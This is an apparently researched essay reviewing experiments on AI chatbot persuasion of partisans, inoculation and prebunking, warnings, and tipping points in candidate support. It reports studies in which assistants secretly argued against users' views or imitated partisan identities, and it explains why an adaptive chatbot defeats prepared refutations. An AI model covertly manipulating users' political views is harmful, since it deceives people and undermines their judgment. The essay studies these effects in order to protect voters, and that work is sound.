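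Noticing persuasion doesn't necessarily stop it either. In the eight-week experiment, people whose assistant secretly argued against their view of basic income rated it slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) than other people rated theirs, and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. People who had one openly persuasive conversation rated that chatbot far more biased (by 1.28 standard deviations) than a chatbot on a neutral topic, yet the conversation was far more persuasive than the hidden arguments. People can therefore think a chatbot is biased and still change their minds. The comparison doesn't show that openness helps, because the open conversation contained much more argument.

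### What if the AI poses as a fellow partisan?

A persuader could go further and pretend to be on the voter's side. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version of this with 4,955 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages about vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportations using the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans, but without naming a party. Overall, messages in the style of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those in the other party's style or with no partisan style.

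There were two exceptions. Using the style of the reader's own party rather than the other party's added 4.3 points when the message claimed that American elections are rigged, and 3.7 points when it opposed vaccine mandates. Readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time, so a more convincing imitation might have a larger effect.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues made the chatbot's party explicit, and a disagreeing chatbot from people's own party still didn't change their position. But these people came to see their party as further from their own view than did people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them. The difference was 5.4 points out of 100, and 3.9 points remained at least four weeks later. An AI posing as a fellow partisan might therefore mislead people about what their party believes, even if it can't persuade them directly. Because cues from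 party leaders change attitudes, a false impression of the party could matter later.

None of these experiments had an AI convince loyal voters that it was a human member of their party and then argue for the rival candidate. Evidence from human messengers suggests that this disguise would raise trust more than it would change opinions. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025), people judged a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When the messenger came from their own party rather than the other party, trust was 1.0 points higher among Republicans and 1.3 points higher among Democrats on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for the proposal was only about 0.4 points higher in both groups.

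Even a real party leader doesn't always persuade supporters to act. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports a trial of YouTube ads showing Trump speaking about COVID-19 vaccines. The estimated gain was 103 vaccinations in the average county that received the ads, but the evidence for any effect was weak. A chatbot pretending to be an ordinary Republican would have far less authority than Trump, though unlike an ad, it could answer a voter's objections.

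## Can people be inoculated, and does prior commitment help?

People can resist an argument without distrusting its source if they already know the answer to it. Inoculation warns people that an argument is coming and refutes a weak form of it, so that they have an answer ready. If inoculation works, committed partisans may already be partly inoculated, because many have heard the other side's arguments, and their own side's replies, for years.

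The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination, in which a weakened virus prompts the body to build defenses against the full one. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes a treatment with two parts. People first have to feel a threat, meaning they realize that someone could attack their belief, which motivates them to prepare a defense. Then they read some weak arguments against the belief along with refutations they can use in that defense.

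### Beliefs that nobody attacks

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, worked with cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society accepts and hardly anyone questions. These included the beliefs that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis. He argued that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a case against a belief will feel sure of it but have no practice defending it.

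His subjects were 168 students at the University of Illinois. Their average belief in the truisms was 12.44 on a 15-point scale without an attack, and 9.94 after reading an attack of about 600 words. Some students prepared for the attack by reading two arguments for the belief, a refutation of two arguments against it, or both. The attack used either the arguments they had seen refuted or new ones. The table shows how strongly they believed the truisms afterwards.

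| Preparation | Attack with refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutations alone protected students almost completely against the arguments they covered, but not at all against new ones. Supporting arguments alone gave little protection, even though students who read only these had the strongest beliefs before any attack (13.48). So a belief can score high on a survey and still be easy to weaken.

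Students who read both supporting arguments and refutations resisted new arguments nearly as well as familiar ones. McGuire thought the refutations showed them that their belief was open to attack, so they took the supporting arguments more seriously. In two earlier studies, refutation alone had also protected people against new arguments, but those studies left two days or a week between the preparation and the attack. He suspected people had used the time to think of their own reasons.

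Inoculation can protect mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones. It helped students hold on to the belief that healthy people should have a chest X-ray every year, which few doctors today would recommend.

### Untested loyalties and practiced ones

Suppose two lifelong Democrats both call themselves strong partisans on the standard survey question. One lives in a town where everyone votes Democratic and has never had to explain why she does. The other argues about politics with Republican relatives every Thanksgiving. The theory predicts that the first will be much easier to persuade, because she may hear her first serious case for the other side from a chatbot, while the second has had years of practice answering such arguments.

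Loyalty to a major party is rarely a truism as a whole, because the other party constantly attacks it, but parts of it can be. A supporter may have heard many criticisms of a candidate's tax plan but none of the candidate's record on veterans, which the supporter has always taken for granted. A chatbot that asked enough questions could find the part the supporter has never had to defend.

McGuire cautioned that his results might not apply to controversial beliefs. People who already know that others dispute their belief don't need a refutation to alert them, so supporting arguments might help them more than they helped his students. Such people might even avoid refutations, because these would remind them how strong the opposing case is. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) tested inoculation on a controversial issue in marketing and found that supporting arguments gave people some resistance, but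 refutations gave more. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, argued that people must actually defend a disputed belief to become resistant. Their results supported this, which lends some support to the idea that arguing with family works as an inoculation.

The evidence from AI conversations is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, conspiracy believers who had already encountered more counterarguments were not clearly more resistant to persuasion. However, those who remembered the counterarguments as weak changed their beliefs less, as inoculation theory predicts.

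### Inoculating a candidate's supporters

Michael Pfau and his colleagues applied inoculation theory to election campaigns. A campaign can tell its supporters what the opponent is about to say and why it is wrong. For example, it might warn them that they will hear about the candidate's missed votes, and explain that she missed them because she was caring for her father. This could work whether or not the criticism is fair, so a campaign could also use it to make supporters resist criticism that is true.

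In their 1988 study, Pfau and Burgoon measured people's views only after the attack. Fransen and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear why inoculated people end up with stronger views. Suppose inoculated supporters rate their candidate at 84 after an attack and other supporters rate her at 80. The inoculation may have made them more resistant, or it may have worked as an ordinary advertisement that raised their rating by 4 points before the attack. The same problem affects comparisons by strength of partisanship. If strong partisans respond more warmly to anything their candidate sends them, inoculation will seem to make them especially resistant even if it doesn't.

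Banas and Rains combined the results of many inoculation studies in a 2010 meta-analysis. Judging by the effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues quote from it, inoculated people resisted attacks about 0.4 standard deviations better than unprepared people, and about 0.2 better than people given only supporting arguments. Only about half the studies made the second comparison, and some found no benefit or a negative effect. The meta-analysis left out all of McGuire's own experiments because he hadn't reported enough statistics.

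Fransen and colleagues repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students and two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is important. Two to seven days after the preparation, the students read a strong attack on each belief. Belief fell by 1.40 points on the 15-point scale among inoculated students, 2.40 among those given supporting arguments and 2.22 among those given nothing. Inoculation prevented more than a third of the loss seen in students given nothing. The benefit was clear for education, but on antibiotics inoculated students did not differ significantly from unprepared ones.

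The experiment may exaggerate the benefit. Fransen and colleagues dropped anyone who rated either belief below 10, but they collected these ratings after the preparation. If reading counterarguments pushed some doubtful students below 10, the inoculated group lost its weakest believers before the attack began.

Truisms have also become harder to find. When the researchers tested the health beliefs from McGuire's original work on 56 students, average agreement ranged from 6.25 to 11.73. If people now hear almost every belief disputed somewhere, fewer voters may have the untested loyalty that is most fragile according to the theory.

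### Teaching people to spot manipulation

It is hard to refute an argument in advance without knowing what it will be. Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and their colleagues at Cambridge therefore developed a broader form of prebunking (building resistance before people meet a false claim). Their version teaches people to recognize techniques that many misleading messages share, rather than defending one belief. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million users in YouTube's advertising slot. The videos gave weakened examples of emotional language, false choices between two options, and scapegoating.

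One such lesson could help with thousands of claims, but Fransen and colleagues argue that it leaves out an essential part of McGuire's method. His treatment makes people think about why they hold a particular belief, while a lesson on techniques only helps them notice manipulative messages. Noticing may not be enough, since the openly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week experiment changed people's views even though they thought it was biased.

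Researchers also disagree about whether prebunking improves people's judgment or just makes them suspicious of everything. Here are invented results for two lessons given to similar groups of people:

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 70% | 40% |
| Lesson that improves judgment | 70% | 25% |
| Lesson that increases suspicion | 55% | 25% |

If an experiment uses only false headlines, a lesson that also makes people reject more true headlines can look as successful as one that doesn't. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, cite a recent meta-analysis by van der Linden, Simchon and Lewandowsky which found that inoculation helps people tell reliable information from unreliable. Van der Linden is one of the method's main developers, so confirmation from researchers with no stake in it would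 be valuable. Even if inoculation improves judgment on average, each new version needs to be tested on true claims as well as false ones.

### Prebunking election rumors in 2024

Linegar and colleagues tested AI-written prebunking on 5,432 registered American voters between October 24 and November 4, 2024, just before the presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to one of two topics, noncitizens voting or inaccurate voter rolls. People either read prebunking on that topic or, as a comparison, material on making a voting plan and on voting rights for people with felony convictions.

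OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prebunking material, using a prompt the team had refined in earlier work. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) had found no evidence that AI-written articles worked less well than human-written ones. In the later study, about one participant in ten read the material as articles. The rest discussed it with a chatbot, which followed a script but could answer questions.

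Next, everyone read two published articles spreading rumors on their subject. The articles included one about claims that thousands of noncitizens were registered in Nevada and one about voters supposedly more than 150 years old. Participants then rated their agreement with the rumor from 0 to 10, as they had at the start. Between November 11 and 15, after Donald Trump had won, 4,385 of them answered again.

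Right after reading the articles, people who had received the prebunking agreed with the rumor 0.32 points less than the comparison group. Agreement had risen by about 0.19 points in the comparison group and fallen by about 0.13 in the prebunking group. So the prebunking more than canceled the effect of the articles, though all these changes are small on an 11-point scale. One to three weeks later, after the election, the difference was 0.20 points, a little over 60 percent of its original size.

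The results by party are the closest the experiment comes to testing prior commitment:

| | Initial agreement with rumor | Effect right away | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.07* |
| Independents | 4.4 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Republicans | 7.0 | −0.31 | −0.19* |

Starred figures could be due to chance. The immediate effect was almost the same in all three groups, although Republicans believed the rumors far more than Democrats did at the start. The prebunking defended a view most Democrats already held, as in McGuire's experiments, but it was closer to a correction for many Republicans, who already believed something like the rumor. It worked about equally well for both parties, much as refutation in McGuire's experiment protected students about equally whether they read it before or after the attack.

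Party averages can't show what happened to the firmest believers, since some Republicans doubted the rumors and some Democrats accepted them. Linegar and colleagues also divided people by ideology. Based on their regression, the immediate effect was about 0.53 points among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals, but only 0.14 among self-described very conservative people and 0.28 among the very liberal. The effect was also small among moderates, at 0.19 points, so it did not simply shrink as ideology grew stronger. Only the difference between conservatives and moderates was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think commitment helps or prevents inoculation.

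The prebunking also reduced agreement with rumors on the subject people had not been assigned, by 0.48 points right away and 0.44 after the election. McGuire's students got no such benefit from refutation alone when the arguments were new. But the two sets of election rumors are closely related, so learning how officials check voter rolls, for example, partly answers both. The chatbot could also draw on general facts about election security from a federal agency.

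These results can't fully settle whether people became more discerning, because Linegar and colleagues didn't ask about any true reports of election problems. They did ask how confident people were that votes nationwide would be counted accurately. The prebunking raised this confidence by 0.16 points on a 0-to-10 scale, most clearly among Republicans. If it had only spread suspicion, confidence should have fallen. The gain was no longer detectable after the election, when winning raised Republicans' confidence by about a full point relative to Democrats'.

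Conversation gave no clear advantage over reading. For rumors on the assigned subject, the estimated effect was larger among people who read articles, though there were too few of them to be sure. One reason may be that 31 percent of the people assigned to a chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Among people who engaged with their material, the overall effect was 0.46 points instead of 0.32. But people engaged somewhat less with the prebunking chatbot than with the comparison one, so the engaged people in the two groups may differ.

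### Preparing people for a persuasive chatbot

The voters in that experiment read fixed articles, and the researchers knew their claims when preparing the refutations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tried to protect people from a chatbot using just the threat half of McGuire's method, a short warning before the conversation. Psychologists have long expected warnings to work. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that experimenters usually don't tell participants that a persuasive message is coming, partly so that it has its full effect.

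The warning was that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

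Across both experiments, the warning cut attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The true reduction could be larger, because the measured change includes some regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

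Orchinik and Rand's warning worked much better than DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning, which had no detectable effect. The wording may matter, since Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned manipulation and one-sided evidence. The subject may matter too, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot corrected factual claims about economics, while Orchinik and Rand's argued about policies and values. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. The earlier disclosure experiments are consistent with this, since disclosure protected British policy opinions much more than Americans' beliefs about conspiracies.

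The main results are averages, so they don't show whether the warning helped firm partisans more than others. The researchers also didn't vary whether the chatbot's arguments were sound. If the warning halved the effect of good and bad arguments alike, it made people harder to persuade without improving their judgment.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more active lesson, a game in which participants played a language model in training. They picked the next word, imitated sample answers and learned which replies people reward. Some examples showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 people then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or steered them toward a featured hotel.

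The game lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 66 percent. Success rates fell for both the charity and the request that imitated a scam. This looks more like general resistance than better judgment. Among people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 versus $63 on average) and less to the scam ($43 versus $61). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that players told the two apart. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused. None of the three scenarios was political, so the experiment provides little evidence about party loyalty.

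### Why an adaptive persuader is harder to prepare for

Because a leaflet makes the same arguments to everyone, a campaign with a copy can prepare its supporters for all of them, but a chatbot can drop an argument that a voter answers well and try another.

Imagine 20 equally good arguments against a candidate. A supporter has answers to 10 of them, and either kind of persuader has room to make 5 arguments properly. A leaflet that uses 5 at random will include, on average, 2.5 that the supporter can't answer. A chatbot that quickly finds out which arguments fail can use 5 that the supporter can't answer. In general:

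unanswered arguments in a random leaflet = arguments used × share the supporter can't answer

unanswered arguments from an adaptive chatbot = arguments used, or all those the supporter can't answer, if that is fewer

Learning 10 answers halves the effect of the leaflet but does nothing against the chatbot. The supporter would need at least 16 answers before the chatbot ran short of arguments the supporter couldn't answer. A real chatbot would waste some time on arguments that fail, so preparation would help somewhat. But the chatbot can also reply to the supporter's answers. A memorized refutation is fixed, like the leaflet, and the supporter may have no response when the chatbot points out a flaw in it.

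Preparing people for a chatbot's arguments is more feasible if those arguments differ in quality. Someone who can answer the three best criticisms of a candidate leaves the chatbot with only weaker ones, however many it has. Velez and Liu's group found that arguments against the belief most central to a person's view changed that view the most, so preparing to defend that one belief well may help more than learning a long list of replies. McGuire's results also support giving people reasons for their belief along with refutations, since that combination held up best against arguments they hadn't seen.

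Lessons on manipulation techniques don't depend on predicting the argument, but they may teach people to look for the wrong things. The YouTube videos taught people to notice emotional language and scapegoating, but Lin and colleagues' chatbots relied on polite, reasoned arguments, and Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots relied on their choice of subjects. A voter watching for insults and false choices would find little wrong with either. Orchinik and Rand's warning about one-sided evidence better fits what these chatbots do, but a voter who suspects that something is missing still has to find out what it is.

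None of these experiments gave partisans both a warning and practice in answering arguments, then had them talk to an adaptive chatbot. Researchers could have a chatbot play the opponent in a practice debate and then explain where its arguments were weak. They could randomly assign strong and weak partisans to that practice, to a warning alone or to neither. A week later, a new chatbot would argue with each person for the rival candidate, using either sound or false claims. If the practice worked as intended, people would resist the false claims more without becoming less willing to accept the sound ones. McGuire's theory predicts that partisans who had rarely had to defend their loyalty would gain the most.

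## Does loyalty give way once enough bad news accumulates?

According to one common idea, committed people hold firm, or even harden, while the bad news is slight, then give way once it reaches a tipping point. Someone who can answer five criticisms of a candidate, for example, may not be able to answer fifty. If loyalty works like this, loyal voters could look resistant in a short experiment even if a few more arguments would change their minds.

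In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) used a mock election to test whether support for a candidate gives way once enough bad news accumulates. They found what looks like a tipping point, but the evidence for it is weak, and they deliberately excluded party loyalty from the experiment.

### A 25-minute primary

The researchers paid 207 non-student adults from eastern Iowa $20 each to take part. Participants registered as Democrats or Republicans, then followed a simulated presidential primary between four invented candidates from their party. For 25 minutes, headlines such as "Rodgers' political philosophy" appeared and disappeared on a computer screen, and participants clicked on the ones that interested them to read about a candidate's positions, character and endorsements.

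After about seven minutes, when the average person had read 15 to 20 items about the four candidates combined, the researchers asked everyone to name a favorite and rate all four from 0 to 100. The computer then randomly assigned each person a level of bad news, so that 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent of the information available from then on went against their preferences. A participant who supported abortion rights, for example, might learn that their favorite opposed those rights. Endorsements from groups the person disliked also counted as bad news, as did unflattering descriptions, such as that a candidate was egotistical. Participants rated the candidates twice more during the campaign and again after voting.

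Redlawsk and colleagues dropped eight people who hadn't finished or hadn't taken the task seriously, and ten who had read unusually few or many items, leaving 189 participants.

People assigned to 10 percent bad news ended up liking their favorite slightly more, much like those assigned to none. Those assigned to 20 percent barely changed their opinion, and those assigned to 40 or 80 percent turned against their favorite. If every piece of bad news lowered a voter's opinion, the 10 percent group should have ended up with lower ratings than the group assigned to none.

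The pattern looked clearer when the researchers regrouped people by how much bad news they had actually read. The 18 people who had read none ended with a lower opinion of their favorite candidate than the two groups that had read only small amounts. In the first of those two groups, about 20 percent of the information was unfavorable on average, yet people grew steadily fonder of their candidate.

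### From bolstering to anxiety

Redlawsk and colleagues explain the pattern by combining two theories that seem to contradict each other. Motivated reasoning accounts for the initial rise. Voters respond to bad news about a favorite candidate by recalling the candidate's good points, which is called bolstering.

One possible explanation for why loyalty might give way comes from affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in 2000. Funck and Lau's *A Meta-Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search* describes it as the main theory political psychologists now use to study emotion. It holds that people have two emotional systems. One produces enthusiasm and keeps them doing what they usually do. The other compares new information with their expectations and makes them anxious when the two don't match. Anxiety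 interrupts their habits, so they pay more attention and learn more. Anxious voters should therefore judge candidates more carefully than calm ones.

Together, the two theories predict that a little bad news sets off bolstering. They also predict that more of it makes the voter anxious, and that an anxious voter reads carefully and takes the bad news into account.

Several of the experiment's other measures fit this account. People took about 7 percent longer to read an unfavorable item about their favorite than a favorable one of the same length (9.2 seconds instead of 8.6 for 30 words). People who saw a little bad news later remembered the most good things about the candidate, as we would expect if they had been bolstering. Negative mood didn't change among people who saw the least bad news. It rose as the bad news increased, then fell back at the highest level, where fewer than one in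 five people still voted for their original favorite.

This evidence doesn't show that anxiety made people change their minds. The researchers measured mood only before the experiment and after the vote, so they can't tell whether the anxiety came before or after the change. The mood scale also includes words for feelings other than anxiety, such as "hostile" and "ashamed". Slow reading is ambiguous too, because a person might linger over an item to argue with it or to take it seriously.

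The researchers tried to make a random half of participants anxious by telling them that future research funding depended on their performance. The instruction was too weak to work, so anxiety remains a plausible but untested explanation for the pattern. The paper reviews earlier experiments with political advertisements, which gave mixed results. In one, anxious people responded more to new information but remembered it less accurately. In another, they remembered the information better but didn't look for more.

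### The curve

To locate the tipping point, Redlawsk and colleagues fitted a curve to the change in people's ratings. If x is the percentage of information about the favorite that was unfavorable, the curve is:

change in rating = 1.207x − 0.055x² + 0.0005x³

This gives the difference from a similar voter who read nothing unfavorable. The first term pushes the rating up, the second pulls it down and soon outweighs the first, and the third pushes it up again when x is large. Some values:

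| Unfavorable information | 0% | 10% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating | 0 | +7.1 | +7.5 | +6.1 | +0.2 | −7.7 | −17.6 |

The tipping point is the top of the curve, where the slope is zero:

1.207 − 0.11x + 0.0015x² = 0, so x ≈ 13.4 or 59.9

Ratings stop rising when about 13 percent of the information is unfavorable, and at about 30 percent they return to the level of a candidate with no bad news. (The paper gives 28 percent, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the printed figures.) The curve therefore implies that a candidate is rated higher with some bad news than with none, as long as it stays below roughly 30 percent of the information.

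The other solution, near 60 percent, is the bottom of the curve, after which ratings climb again. Redlawsk and colleagues suggest that people who met this much bad news gave up on their favorite and started reading about other candidates. That could explain why ratings stopped falling, but not why they would recover. By 80 percent, the curve is back at zero, which implies that a candidate is as popular when four in five items are bad as when none are.

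This part of the curve is best ignored. The last coefficient has only one significant digit, and changing it from 0.0005 to 0.00045 would lower the result at 80 percent by almost 26 points. At the tipping point, the same change would alter the result by only about a tenth of a point.

### How solid is the rise?

It is widely accepted that a lot of bad news hurts a candidate. The more surprising claim, that a little bad news helps, depends on the first part of the curve, where voters have seen only a small amount.

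The slope at zero is the first coefficient, 1.207, with a standard error of 0.712 (p = .092). Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.6, so the true curve could start out flat or slope slightly downward. The two terms that bend the curve are statistically significant (p = .036 and .033), but a curve can bend without rising first. The paper gives no margin of error for the tipping point.

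The comparisons between groups are no stronger as evidence. The three groups with the least bad news did not differ reliably from one another, whether Redlawsk and colleagues used the randomly assigned groups or the regrouped ones. The two groups with the most bad news differed from those three but not from each other. The group results clearly show only that ratings fell when there was a lot of bad news and didn't when there was little.

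Random assignment also provides little evidence about very small amounts of bad news. Even people assigned no bad news met some, because few voters agree with any candidate on everything. On average, 15.5 percent of what they read was unfavorable, which is already past the estimated tipping point. The other four groups averaged 24, 34, 39 and 75 percent, so the rising part of the curve lies below the average of every randomly assigned group.

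Only 18 people in the regrouped data read nothing unfavorable, and they weren't a random sample. Some may have avoided bad news by reading little about their favorite. If one item in ten is unfavorable, the chance of seeing no bad news is 73 percent for someone who reads three items and 12 percent for someone who reads twenty. Someone who has read only three items has also had less opportunity to grow fond of a candidate. The regression adjusts for how much people read, but the simple comparison between groups doesn't.

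Apart from those 18, Redlawsk and colleagues describe the new groups as quartiles, which should not overlap, but the reported spread within the lower groups is too wide for them to be separate. The groups may reflect bad news at a different stage of the campaign from the averages in the table.

An earlier, similar mock primary in New Jersey, reported in Redlawsk's *Hot Cognition or Cool Consideration?* (2002), gives the rise some support. People who had seen bad news about the candidate they had preferred in a mid-campaign poll rated that candidate 86 on average, compared with 77 among those who had seen none. But these groups had 13 and 20 people, who had chosen what to read. The pattern reversed among others who knew in advance that they would have to remember the campaign and justify their vote, with ratings of 69 after bad news and 78 without it. This difference between the patterns narrowly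 missed statistical significance (p = .069). If it is real, bad news raises people's ratings of their candidate only when they don't expect to have to explain their choice.

Researchers do not appear to have directly replicated the 2010 experiment. Larger studies have rarely found backfire, so a rise measured in so few people needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### A steady decline would look similar

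Emmerson (2006), in *The Tipping Point*, had analyzed the same 189 people four years earlier with a simpler model and put the tipping point at about 27 percent, twice the published figure. The model predicts how much people's ratings changed between the second and third polls:

change in rating = 2.12 − 0.0787x

The equation is a straight line that slopes downward from the start, so on this model more bad news always means a worse result and nobody hardened. It predicts a gain of 2.1 points for people who met no bad news, a gain of 1.1 points at 13 percent bad news, no change at 26.9 percent and a loss of 1.8 points at 50 percent. Emmerson takes 26.9 percent as the point where voters start to respond properly to bad news, but the slope is the same on either side of it.

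What happens at 27 percent is that the good and bad news balance. A voter for whom 10 percent of the information is unfavorable has also read 90 percent that is favorable, so it's no surprise if the candidate gains. The same line can be written as:

change in rating = −0.0787 × (x − 27)

The 27 percent figure could be the amount of disagreement people expected. Voters know they won't agree with a favorite on everything, so disagreeing on one issue in ten is good news and disagreeing on half is bad news. Ordinary learning would explain this response without bolstering or anxiety.

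Emmerson's line is weak evidence too. Its slope is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .037), which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, and a similar model for the first two polls found no significant effect of bad news by itself. Still, the same data can support either a rise and fall that peaks at 13 percent or a steady decline that crosses zero at 27 percent, so the experiment hasn't established a tipping point.

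### When real politicians say false things

Other researchers have used fact-checks to vary the amount of bad news about real politicians. In *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2019) showed Americans statements by either Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders, told them which were true, and asked how they felt about the politician before and after. About 1,500 people took part, according to Northeastern University's *Learning that Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump lied doesn't change supporters' opinions*. In an earlier experiment, the team had shown people equal numbers of true and false statements by Trump, and their feelings toward him had not changed. The researchers wondered whether the true statements had offset the false ones, so this time they showed some people many more false statements than true ones.

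Equal numbers of true and false statements again made no difference to people's feelings about a politician. Mostly false statements lowered those feelings by about 2 points out of 100, from 45 to 43, a drop the researchers call "extremely small" (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018, *Does truth matter to voters?*). The results for Trump and Sanders were similar.

Aird and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in Australia with Bill Shorten, then leader of the Labor party, and Malcolm Turnbull, then the Liberal prime minister. Their 370 participants saw four false statements from one of the two men, along with either four true statements or only one. One false statement was Shorten's claim that nine in ten Australians spend more than 90 minutes a day commuting. Support for the politician didn't change significantly among participants who saw four true statements. Among those who saw only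 one, support fell whether or not he was on their side, and feelings toward him dropped from 48 to 39 points.

British results did not fit this pattern. In *Would I lie to you?*, Prike, Reason and colleagues (2023) used the same two mixtures of true and false statements, this time from four members of Parliament, in experiments with 248 and 222 people. Participants became less willing to vote for politicians from their own party and felt colder toward them, regardless of the proportion of false statements.

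| Country | Half the statements false | Four in five false |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No change | Very small fall |
| Australia | No clear change | Clear fall |
| Britain (own party's politicians) | Fall | Fall |

The American and Australian rows look like a threshold between 50 and 80 percent, but two amounts can't show one. Here are two invented patterns that would give exactly the same results in such an experiment:

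| Share of statements that are false | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

If support declines steadily, a politician who is wrong half the time loses nothing because people expected no better. Briony Swire-Thompson similarly suggests, in Northeastern University's account, that feelings may have barely changed because people already have little faith in politicians. Prike and colleagues suggest that their British participants expected politicians to be right more than half the time, so an equal mix of true and false statements was enough to disappoint them. But if the decline were steady, British ratings should still have fallen further when four statements in five were false. The samples may have been too small to show this.

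These experiments also had no condition with only a few false statements, so they can't test whether a little bad news helps a politician. The amount of bad news people tolerate clearly depends on the setting, so there is no reason to treat 13 percent, or any other figure, as a general limit. On the 2010 curve, a candidate would lose a lot of support if half of what voters learned was unfavorable, yet in America and Australia the same proportion of false statements did no clear damage. False claims about commuting are a different kind of bad news from a favorite's opposition to abortion rights, and voters already knew the American and Australian politicians.

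Accumulated bad news does seem to matter. *Counting the Pinocchios* (Agadjanian, Bakhru and colleagues, 2019) compared a negative fact-check of a single statement with a summary of a politician's whole record. In three survey experiments with two prominent elected officials, the summary did more damage. People from the politician's own party were not consistently more resistant than people from the other party, which counts against the idea that partisans need far more bad news than others before they respond. But the experiments compared only two amounts of bad news, so they can't show whether support declines steadily or drops at a threshold.

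In the closest AI evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Persuasion seems to build steadily as claims accumulate, but a straight-line estimate wouldn't show a threshold at which loyalty gives way, even if there were one.

### No party loyalty to overcome

Even if the 2010 experiment had provided strong evidence of a tipping point, it would not have shown that partisan commitment has one. Redlawsk and colleagues chose a primary so that partisanship would not affect the results. All four candidates belonged to the participant's own party, so participants could switch candidates without giving up any loyalty to their party.

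Attachment to the candidates was also weak. Participants had never heard of them and had picked a favorite after seven minutes. The average ratings of these favorites ranged from about 55 to 75 out of 100, which is mild approval. In Redlawsk's New Jersey experiment, 18 of the 64 people polled during the campaign later voted for someone other than the candidate they had preferred.

Redlawsk and colleagues expect strong partisans in a general election to have a much higher tipping point, and perhaps people with firm ideologies too, but they tested neither group. They also expect that it would take far more bad news to reach the tipping point in a real campaign, because supporters have known the candidates for years.

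Some arithmetic shows how much more. Suppose, only for illustration, that 28 percent really was the point at which bad news began to cost a candidate support. By Emmerson's count, participants read about 11 items about their favorite between the first and third polls, so three unfavorable ones would have been enough. Now take a longtime supporter who remembers 200 things about a candidate, 20 of them bad. She would have to learn 50 more bad things, and nothing good, before the unfavorable share reached 28 percent:

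(20 + 50) ÷ (200 + 50) = 28 percent

If she also heard 50 good things from her own side in the meantime, it would take about 70 criticisms. A chatbot is unlikely to make that many in one conversation, though an assistant she used every day might over several months.

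## Do models of sudden attitude change fit the evidence?

A longtime supporter who keeps hearing criticisms of her candidate could lose her loyalty gradually or all at once. Some psychologists expect a sudden loss, because they think opinions that people care about work differently from opinions they don't. Their models define a tipping point precisely enough to test. Researchers have found that people who care about an issue tend to hold extreme opinions on it, as the models predict, but they have not shown that such people jump from one side to the other when they change their minds.

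### Dimensions and categories

In 1994, the social psychologists Bibb Latané and Andrzej Nowak proposed the catastrophe theory of attitudes, named after a branch of mathematics that studies how a small, smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden change in the outcome. For example, pressing a light switch a little harder does nothing until it flips, and easing off doesn't flip it back.

In one model of sudden attitude change, an unimportant opinion is a position on a dimension. Most people are near the middle, and new information moves them a little at a time. An important opinion is more like a category. People are for or against, with few in between, and anyone who changes sides does so abruptly.

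### An attitude as a network

Han van der Maas, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues have developed a model to explain why important opinions might behave like this. They adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how the tiny magnets inside iron line up. In their version, an attitude is a network of beliefs, feelings and habits, and the links between these make them more consistent with one another.

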